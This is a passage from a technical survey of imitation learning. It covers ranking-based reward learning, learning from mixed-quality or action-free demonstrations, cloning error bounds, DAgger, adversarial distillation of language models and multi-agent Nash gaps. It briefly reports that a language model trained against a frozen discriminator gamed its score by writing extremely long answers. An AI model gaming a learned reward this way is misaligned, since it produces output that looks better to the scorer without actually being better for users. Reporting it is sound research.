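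Runs from one noisy clone vary much less. On the two-lane road, every comparison between noise levels rules out the same rewards, so comparisons after the first add no information.

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. The demonstrations came from partly trained programs, and the scores are again for the best of three training runs:

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Cloning | GAIL | D-REX |
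|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,700 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | −116 | 85 | 973 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83.4 | 62.4 | 248 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 554 | 801 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −9.5 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on all nine tasks except Pong. GAIL did better than D-REX on Hopper, where it scored more than twice the average demonstration. GAIL is trained to match the demonstrator, which doesn't explain a score that high. The noise assumption held up in these tests, since the clones' scores fell almost steadily as noise increased, until they reached the level of random play.

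*SPLASH!* (2025) adapts the idea to long contests against an opponent. Like D-REX, it can rank doing nothing below acting at random, so the learned reward favours taking action. On a capture-the-flag task, its reward accurately predicted returns for runs that were better than any in its training data.

### When half or more of the data is bad

Large data sets often combine recordings from many people, and nobody may have ranked or scored them. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates quality from the differences between demonstrators. Each demonstrator $i$ has an unknown expertise level $\alpha_i$, the share of their state-action pairs that comes from an optimal policy. The remaining pairs come from a worse policy shared by all demonstrators.

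Their method, LEOS-IL, trains a classifier to predict who produced each pair. Let $f$ be the probability that a pair is optimal, for a data set in which half the pairs are. If all demonstrators contribute the same number of pairs, the probability that the pair came from demonstrator $i$ is

$$P(i|s,a) = \frac{\alpha_i f + (1-\alpha_i)(1-f)}{\sum_j\big[\alpha_j f + (1-\alpha_j)(1-f)\big]}.$$

If two demonstrators have levels 0.9 and 0.1, a pair that is certain to be optimal has a 90 per cent chance of coming from the first. A pair that the classifier attributes to the first demonstrator is therefore probably good. If both levels were 0.5, a pair's quality could not be inferred from who produced it.

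The learner knows neither the levels nor $f$, so it estimates them in turn:

1. Guess the levels at random.
2. Train $f$ so that the formula predicts the right demonstrator.
3. Set each level to the share of that demonstrator's pairs with $f$ above 1/2, and return to step 2.
4. If the levels end up almost equal, start again with new guesses.
5. Ask an expert whether five of the pairs are good, and reverse all the labels if most of the answers disagree.

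The last step is needed because replacing $f$ with $1-f$ and every $\alpha_i$ with $1-\alpha_i$ leaves the formula unchanged, so the recordings can separate two kinds of behaviour but can't show which one is good. Asking one question worked about as well as asking five.

The learner then trains with $-\ln(1-f)$ as its reward, while continuing to correct $f$ and the set of recorded pairs it treats as optimal.

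The tests used six demonstrators with 5,000 pairs each. Their levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test, so half the data was optimal, and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other, so a tenth of the data was optimal. For comparison, Pan and colleagues trained GAIL on all the data and on the optimal part alone, which a real user couldn't identify.

| Task | Optimal share | Data average | GAIL, all data | GAIL, optimal part | LEOS-IL |
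|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 50% | 4,016 | 1,387 | 5,660 | 6,085 |
| HalfCheetah | 50% | 9,989 | 3,036 | 9,278 | 8,751 |
| Swimmer | 50% | 191 | 77 | 294 | 305 |
| Walker2d | 50% | 3,097 | 949 | 3,703 | 3,959 |
| Ant | 10% | 1,816 | 1,440 | 5,542 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 10% | 5,222 | 3,163 | 9,194 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 10% | 71 | 37 | 244 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 10% | 1,063 | 738 | 3,533 | 2,962 |

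In every row of the table, LEOS-IL scored at least twice as much as GAIL trained on all the data. A policy that matched the demonstrations exactly would earn their average score, but GAIL always scored less than that. Pan and colleagues attribute GAIL's low scores to its assumption that all the demonstrations are optimal. That assumption explains why GAIL would do no better than the average, but not why it did worse.

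They also tested robust imitation learning (RIL), a 2020 method that trains a classifier on its own guesses about which pairs are good. RIL assumes that most pairs are good, which would make the larger of two groups the one to imitate. When only 50 per cent are good, group size doesn't show which group to imitate, and at 10 per cent the larger group is the wrong one. The classifier then trains on its own wrong guesses and makes more of them. On Ant, RIL scored 102 with half the data optimal and 2 with a tenth, while the worse of the two policies that generated the data scores 1,266.

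The data suited LEOS-IL because they followed its model exactly. All six demonstrators shared one good policy and one bad one, whereas real drivers have their own bad habits. Pan and colleagues also set the share of data to be treated as optimal to its true average. When they set it to 20 per cent on Ant instead of the true 10 per cent, the score fell from 5,932 to 1,757.

*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) gets its quality labels from written critiques that mark each action as good or bad. It keeps sequences with several good marks in a row as probable expert data. Requiring longer sequences makes the filter stricter.

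### Watching without seeing the actions

Other researchers gave the learner less information, so that it could use recordings that don't include data on the expert's actions, such as online videos. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that learn from the expert's states alone.

GAIL can't use such recordings because its discriminator needs the action. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, replaced the action with the next state. Their method, GAIfO, which they first released in 2018, solves

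$$\min_\pi\max_D\; E_\pi[\ln D(s,s')] + E_{\pi_E}[\ln(1-D(s,s'))].$$

In GAIfO, the learner tries to have the same effect on the world as the expert, possibly through different actions. If a car had two buttons that both changed lanes, the lane change wouldn't reveal which one the driver pressed, and GAIfO wouldn't need that information. In the car with reversed controls, the learner can copy the decisive driver's move to the right lane by pressing "stay". GAIL would instead reward it for pressing "switch", which keeps it in the left lane.

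A discriminator that receives pairs of states can distinguish the hesitant driver from the one who changes lanes at every step. Matching single states would lose the information needed to do this.

Torabi and colleagues tested GAIfO on simulated control tasks with well-trained experts. It performed about as well as GAIL, which also used the expert's actions, and in most tests it beat two earlier methods for learning without actions. One of these, behavioural cloning from observation, infers the missing actions and then clones them, so its errors can accumulate as they do in ordinary cloning. When GAIfO learned from raw images, it fell short of the expert, which had learned from exact positions and speeds. But it matched a learner that had the true reward and only images as input, so the loss probably came from the images and not from the missing actions.

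Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Their learner first learns from a small set of random movements which states lead to which. It then uses this knowledge to measure how far its own states are from the expert's. On several simulated robots, it reached expert-level performance from one or a few recordings without actions.

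GAIfO, which learns from states alone, copies a poor demonstrator as faithfully as GAIL does. T-REX also learns its reward without seeing actions, but it uses a ranking of the recordings, so it can outperform the demonstrator.

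## Copying actions or matching behaviour: how many demonstrations each needs

The usual argument against behavioural cloning is that its errors compound, because each mistake can carry the clone further from the situations in the recordings. A learner that matches the expert's behaviour over whole runs can avoid this because it trains on the results of its own actions. In GAIL's tests, cloning did much worse than GAIL when there were few recordings, which fits the argument. But later theoretical work showed that a very common form of cloning suffers much less from long runs than researchers had believed.

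Most of this theory assumes a fixed number of steps, $T$, no discounting, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A task with discount factor $\gamma$ behaves roughly like one with $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

### How one slip becomes many

Ross and Bagnell published the standard analysis in 2010, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate it. Suppose the clone would choose wrongly at a fraction $\epsilon$ of the steps in the expert's own runs. The chance of at least one mistake in a run is then at most $\epsilon T$. After the first mistake, the clone may be somewhere no recording covers, and at worst it earns nothing from then on, which costs at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives

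$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \epsilon T^2.$$

The two-lane road is too forgiving to show this. The decisive driver's recordings start in the left lane, so a clone that slips back there knows what to do. Suppose instead that there is a grass verge beside the right lane, and that runs start in the right lane. The right lane is worth 1 per step and the verge 0. The driver never touches the grass, so the recordings don't show how to get off it. A clone that slips with probability 0.001 at each step, and then stays on the grass, loses

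$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-0.999^t\big),$$

which is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200. Doubling the length of the run almost quadruples the loss. If the clone knew how to steer straight back, the losses would be only about 0.1 and 0.2.

DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, gets the missing information by asking the expert for it:

1. Clone the expert from the first recordings.
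2. Let the current policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain, and return to step 2.

Once the clone has slid onto the grass, the expert's answer shows it how to get back. How much this helps depends on the recovery cost $c$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the grass example, $c$ is 1. DAgger's bound grows with $cT$, so when $c$ is small it is linear in the run length $T$. If the car slid into a ditch that nobody could drive out of, $c$ would be about $T$ and the bound would again be quadratic.

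DAgger also needs more from the expert, who has to be available throughout training and know how to recover from mistakes they would never have made themselves. Foster and colleagues note that this access is often expensive or impossible, and that learning from fixed recordings remains the dominant practice.

### Good experts are easier to copy

Ross and Bagnell assumed an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation. In the same year, Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, also allowed experts who choose at random. Their learner trains a classifier for each step and always takes the predicted action. If the prediction differs from the expert's action at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time at every step, then for any expert

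$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi_E) - 2\sqrt{\epsilon}\,T^2.$$

The square root comes from splitting states into two groups. In the first group, the expert takes the learner's predicted action with probability at least $1-\theta$, so assuming that they always agree there adds at most $\theta T^2$ to the bound. The other states account for at most a fraction $\epsilon/\theta$ of the expert's visits at each step and add at most $(\epsilon/\theta)T^2$. The sum of these two terms is smallest when $\theta=\sqrt\epsilon$.

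For a good expert there is another bound. If the expert falls short of the optimal return by $\Delta$, then

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi_E) - \big(4\epsilon T^3 + \Delta\big).$$

Quality helps because a learner can mispredict an optimal expert's actions without doing any worse. If an expert tosses a coin between two actions in every state, no fixed prediction can be right more than half the time. But if that expert is optimal, both actions must be optimal, so a learner that always picks the same one loses nothing. The hesitant driver, who tosses a coin in the left lane, isn't optimal if the right lane is better. A clone restricted to one action per lane will be wrong half the time in the left lane, whether it switches at once and does better than the driver or stays there forever and does worse.

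Both bounds are informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(4T^2)$, because above that the permitted loss exceeds the total reward available. For a ten-step task, the error rate must be under 0.25 per cent. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 10, the classifier can err at most 0.025 per cent of the time if the expert is optimal, but only 0.0025 per cent if the expert is arbitrary. Achieving a lower error rate takes more demonstrations, so knowing that the expert is good can greatly reduce the number needed.

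### What matching whole runs gains

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, put cloning, DAgger and adversarial training into one framework. They treat each method as a game in which a discriminator looks for a function whose average differs between learner and expert. Such an average is called a moment, and feature expectations are an example. The methods differ in which functions the discriminator may use and whose runs it examines:

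| What the learner matches | What it needs besides recordings | Worst-case gap grows with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, over its own runs | The environment | $\epsilon T$ | Abbeel and Ng's method, GAIL |
| Long-run values, over the expert's runs | Nothing | $\epsilon T^2$ | Cloning |
| Long-run values, over its own runs | The environment and an expert who answers questions | $\epsilon cT$ | DAgger |

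Here $\epsilon$ is the largest average difference per step that the discriminator can find, with all functions scaled to the same range. In the first row, the imitation gap is a sum of $T$ differences in reward, so it is at most proportional to $\epsilon T$. The cloning row uses another way of writing the same gap:

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi) = E_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(Q_t^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) - E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s_t)}\,Q_t^{\pi}(s_t,a)\Big)\Big].$$

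$Q_t^\pi(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and then following the learner's policy. The learner can compare actions using the expert's runs alone, but each $Q$ can be as large as $T$, which causes the extra factor of $T$.

The table makes matching look better than it is, because the same $\epsilon$ is harder to reach in some rows than in others. The clone that slips once in a thousand steps spends 4.9 per cent of a 100-step run on the grass, and a discriminator applied to the learner's own runs detects this 4.9 per cent. To reduce that to 0.1 per cent, the learner has to slip about fifty times less often. Swamy and colleagues prove that when mistakes are permanent, a fixed error rate in even one state can lead to a total loss that grows with $T^2$, whichever method produced the policy.

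Matching can also make the search for a policy much harder. Suppose each step offers two actions and every sequence of actions leads somewhere different. Over 20 steps there are about a million sequences, and a learner that matches whole runs has to find the right one. A cloner makes 20 separate two-way choices, one at each step of the expert's run.

Matching behaviour also doesn't always make the best use of demonstrations, because a learner that exactly matches the averages of a small sample reproduces its chance fluctuations too. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) constructs a problem with two states and two actions where matching the averages of $N$ demonstrations can lose an amount proportional to $T/\sqrt N$, so quadrupling the demonstrations only halves the loss. Once there are enough demonstrations, the same increase cuts the bound for an earlier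 method, Mimic-MD, to a quarter.

### Cloning with the right loss

Foster and colleagues questioned whether cloning really needs so many more demonstrations for long runs. The older analysis covers a learner that minimises the number of wrong predictions. In practice, most cloning maximises the probability of the recorded actions, or equivalently minimises the logarithmic loss $-\sum\log\pi(a|s)$. For this version, with $n$ recorded runs and an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

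$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

$R$ is the largest total reward that a run can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R=T$ and the gap between the expert and the learner grows linearly with the length of the run. With a million candidates and 95 per cent confidence, about 1,400 recordings guarantee that the learner's reward falls short of the expert's by at most a tenth of $R$, whether runs last 100 steps or 200. The guarantee holds even if the expert performs poorly, because it only compares the learner with the expert.

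The proof is based on whole runs rather than single steps. The gap is at most $R$ times the probability that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run. Their runs are the same until the first disagreement, so this probability doesn't depend on which of them chooses the actions. Training with the logarithmic loss controls this probability directly, because it fits the probabilities of complete runs.

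The result requires that the set of candidate policies contain the expert's policy and not grow too quickly with the length of the run. The second requirement usually means that the learner uses the same rule, or at least the same parameters, at every step. The verge example shows why the second requirement matters. Suppose there are 1,000 recordings of 100 steps each. A learner with one rule for the right lane has 100,000 examples of the driver staying there, so it can rule out slip rates much above 1 in 100,000. At that rate, it would lose about 0.05 per run. A learner with a separate rule for each step has only 1,000 examples per rule, so a slip rate of 1 in 1,000 is still plausible. At that rate, it would lose 4.9 per run.

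With shared rules, DAgger's queries do not generally improve how the gap grows with the length of the run. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions where no method can guarantee a gap that shrinks faster than $T/n$, even if it can question the expert and knows the transition probabilities. This holds even though recovering from a mistake in this problem involves a loss of at most 1. With separate rules for each step, DAgger can still do better than cloning. Queries can also help when some steps are harder to learn than others. In one of their examples, the expert's choice at the first step is very hard to learn, but the right choice at the second step makes up for any error. A learner that can ask about the second step needs only a few runs, while one with fixed recordings has to learn the hard first step.

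The guarantee is weaker for an expert who acts at random. Apart from constants and smaller terms, it becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \sigma^2 = E_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T\big(V_t(s_t)-Q_t(s_t,a_t)\big)^2\Big].$$

$V_t$ and $Q_t$ are the expert's own long-run values, so $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect the return. It can be as large as $T^2$, in which case the number of demonstrations again grows quadratically with $T$. For an expert who mixes only equally good actions, $\sigma^2$ is zero, which agrees with Syed and Schapire's finding that optimal experts are easier to copy. The hesitant driver is also fairly easy to copy. If the right lane is worth 1 and the left 0, $\sigma^2$ is about 2 however long the run lasts, because hesitating for a moment lowers the return only slightly and the driver soon moves over.

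In the experiments, clones of a simulated walking robot and of a program playing the Atari game Beam Rider fell no further behind their experts as runs got longer, with total reward scaled to stay the same. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, the gap did grow. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complicated policy. They gave the learner the same type of network as the expert, so a suitable policy was always available. A person's driving may not match any policy in the learner's class, for instance because the person hears a siren that the learner can't. If even the best policy in that class makes a wrong prediction at a fixed fraction of steps, the older quadratic penalty for longer runs can return.

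The theory also doesn't imply that a few demonstrations are enough. GAIL learned some tasks from four demonstrations, but with so few and a large neural network, the bound for behavioural cloning is far too loose to guarantee anything.

### Giving adversarial training a head start

Ho and Ermon suggested starting GAIL from a cloned policy to reduce the practice it needs, but several later studies found that this barely helped, because the policy got worse as soon as adversarial training began. Xu, Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the reward in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026). Training starts with a good policy but a random reward, which can push the policy away from what it has learned.

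Xu and colleagues clone the expert and use the clone's log-probabilities, $\ln\pi_{\text{clone}}(a|s)$, as the starting reward, so a single round of cloning supplies both the policy and the reward. This remedy assumes a soft-optimal expert. By Cao and colleagues' formula, such an expert's log-probabilities differ from the true reward only by state values, which cancel along a run except at the start, where they are the same for every policy. The difference in return between any two policies is therefore the same under the expert's log-probabilities as under the true reward.

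They prove a bound for tasks with a finite number of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$. After many rounds of practice, what remains of it is proportional to

$$T\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|}{N}}.$$

This term is the same if only the policy is pretrained, so by this analysis the new reward reduces the practice needed but not the number of demonstrations. The term grows with $T$ and shrinks with $N$ in the same way as Foster and colleagues' worst-case bound for cloning a random expert with shared rules. The two bounds measure task difficulty differently, so comparing them can't settle which method needs fewer demonstrations. But they don't show the large advantage for matching that the 2010 argument suggested.

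One of the terms that depend on practice is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the clone visits a state to how often the expert does. This ratio is finite for a soft-optimal expert, because such an expert reaches every state the clone can reach. It can still be very large if the clone often ends up in a state the expert almost never visits, such as on a roadside verge.

On eight simulated control tasks, the method learned at least as fast as earlier adversarial methods, and on four of them it came close to the expert's performance with much less practice. When only the policy was pretrained, learning was about as slow as with no pretraining. The experts were programs trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, so the method worked even though they weren't built to fit the soft-optimal model.

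### Imitation in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, and an action adds the next token. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers is then behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss and the same parameters at every step, as in Foster and colleagues' theorem. But a small model may be unable to represent a larger model's policy. A model also can't delete a token it has written, so any mistake stays in the text.

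Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared fine-tuning with GAIL and with IQLearn, an IRL method that doesn't need a discriminator. They rewrote IQLearn's objective as cloning with a penalty:

$$\min_{\pi,v}\; E_{\pi_E}\Big[-\log\pi(a|s) + \lambda\big(v(s)+\log\pi(a|s)-\gamma v(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

The second bracketed expression is the reward for which $\pi$ would be soft-optimal with state values $v$, so the penalty keeps this implied reward small. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning. The learner needs only the recorded answers, and it accounts for later tokens through $v(s')$.

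The tasks were summarisation, translation and school mathematics, with models of up to 3 billion parameters. IQLearn improved the quality of answers slightly and their variety more. Quality improved more with small data sets and long answers, where compounding errors should matter most. GAIL had to start from a fine-tuned model and was very hard to stabilise on one of the two model families. It was also slower, taking 451 milliseconds per training update on the smallest model, compared with 196 for IQLearn and 189 for fine-tuning, and it had to generate its own text as well.

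The implied rewards correlated somewhat with quality. On a summarising task, rewards from a version of IQLearn that also generated text had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard quality score, compared with −0.05 for rewards from the fine-tuned model. On mathematics, the correlation was only 0.17.

Later work often uses a stronger language model as the expert. Companies usually sell access to such a model's answers but not to its token probabilities, and *SODA* (2026) describes fine-tuning on those answers as the dominant way to train a smaller model from them. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used adversarial training instead. Their discriminator learns to score the expert's answer above the learner's, with the same formula that T-REX uses for ranked runs, and the learner tries to raise its own score. The expert was GPT-5-Chat,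 which answered about 200,000 prompts. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the results on a test set of chat prompts, where the expert itself scored 51.7:

| Learner | Before training | Fine-tuning | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
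| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

Adversarial training had a modest advantage over fine-tuning, but it appeared for every learner. On Dolly, a set of prompts from a different source, fine-tuning lowered the scores of all three Qwen models by 0.3 to 0.9 points, while adversarial training raised them by 0.9 to 1.6. The fine-tuned model's wording was closer to the expert's, with more short phrases in common, but it scored lower than the adversarially trained model.

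Ye and colleagues still used cloning, first training both the learner and the discriminator on the expert's answers. Skipping this step for the learner lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 50.8 to 49.7, and skipping it for the discriminator lowered the score to 49.0, below plain fine-tuning. The discriminator also had to keep learning. When they froze it, the learner began raising its score within about 300 steps by writing extremely long answers.

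*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by filling half of each discriminator batch with the learner's older answers. A discriminator that trains only on the latest answers can forget old faults, and the learner may then return to them, which is the kind of cycling Christiano had warned about. Including older answers added 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points on average for the same amount of discriminator training. It also reduced the number of times the discriminator did worse than chance from six to one.

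How much the choice of method matters depends partly on the amount of data. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on answers written for either adults or children. Despite the title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations. The discriminator saw only eight features of each answer, such as its length and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A judge model then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, leaving out ties:

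| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| Adversarial training | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then adversarial training | 65.5% | 85.8% |

Adversarial training did better with few demonstrations and fine-tuning with many, although the margins of error overlap slightly at 500 demonstrations. Some of the adversarial method's success came from the features rather than the demonstrations. Maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings without a discriminator won 72.4 per cent of comparisons, about the same as adversarial training with 4,000 demonstrations. After fine-tuning, though, the demonstrations added something that the ratings alone lacked. Adversarial training raised the win rate to 85.8 per cent, while maximising the ratings lowered it to 73.8.

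### When other players can adapt

In a task with a single learner, matching the expert's behaviour perfectly guarantees the expert's return. The learner never reaches states that the expert avoided, so it never has to act in them. In a game, an opponent can lead the learner into those states.

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, study experts who play a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing their own policy alone. They measure how exploitable the learned policies are by the most that any player could gain by deviating:

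$$\text{NashGap}(\pi) = \max_i\Big[\max_{\pi_i'} J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi)\Big].$$

$J_i$ is player $i$'s expected return and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies. For the experts, this gap is zero.

Suppose two expert drivers travel side by side, and neither cuts in because the other would block the attempt. The recordings contain no attempts to cut in and no blocking. A learner can copy one driver's recorded behaviour exactly and still give way to anyone who cuts in, and an opponent who discovers this may gain at every later step. More recordings of the same two experts wouldn't help, because they wouldn't show any blocking either. Bergerault and colleagues prove that even when the learned and expert occupancy measures are identical, the Nash gap can be proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the same order as the largest possible gap.

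Exactly matching the experts' states and actions works if the experts visit every state, but matching states alone doesn't. In one example, two cooperating experts always choose the same action and earn an average of 2/3 per step. A learned pair of policies visits each state as often as the experts do but chooses mismatched actions and earns −1 per step.

A useful guarantee is possible when each expert's policy is dominant, meaning that it is a best response to whatever the others do. With $n$ players and rewards between −1 and 1, cloning then gives

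$$\text{NashGap}(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2n\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average total difference between the learned and expert action probabilities, for the worst-copied player, in states the experts visit. For two players, a discount factor of 0.9 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, this limits the gap to 4 out of a possible 20. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound rises to 400, which is more than the largest possible gap of 200. The quadratic penalty for long runs is back.

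Most games don't have dominant policies, so the guarantee needs an extra term for how much a player's best response can change when the others make small errors. In some games, this term is as large as it can be, even when the experts visit every state. Bergerault and colleagues also show that computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is, in general, at least as hard as computing an equilibrium from scratch, even when all the rewards and transition probabilities are known.
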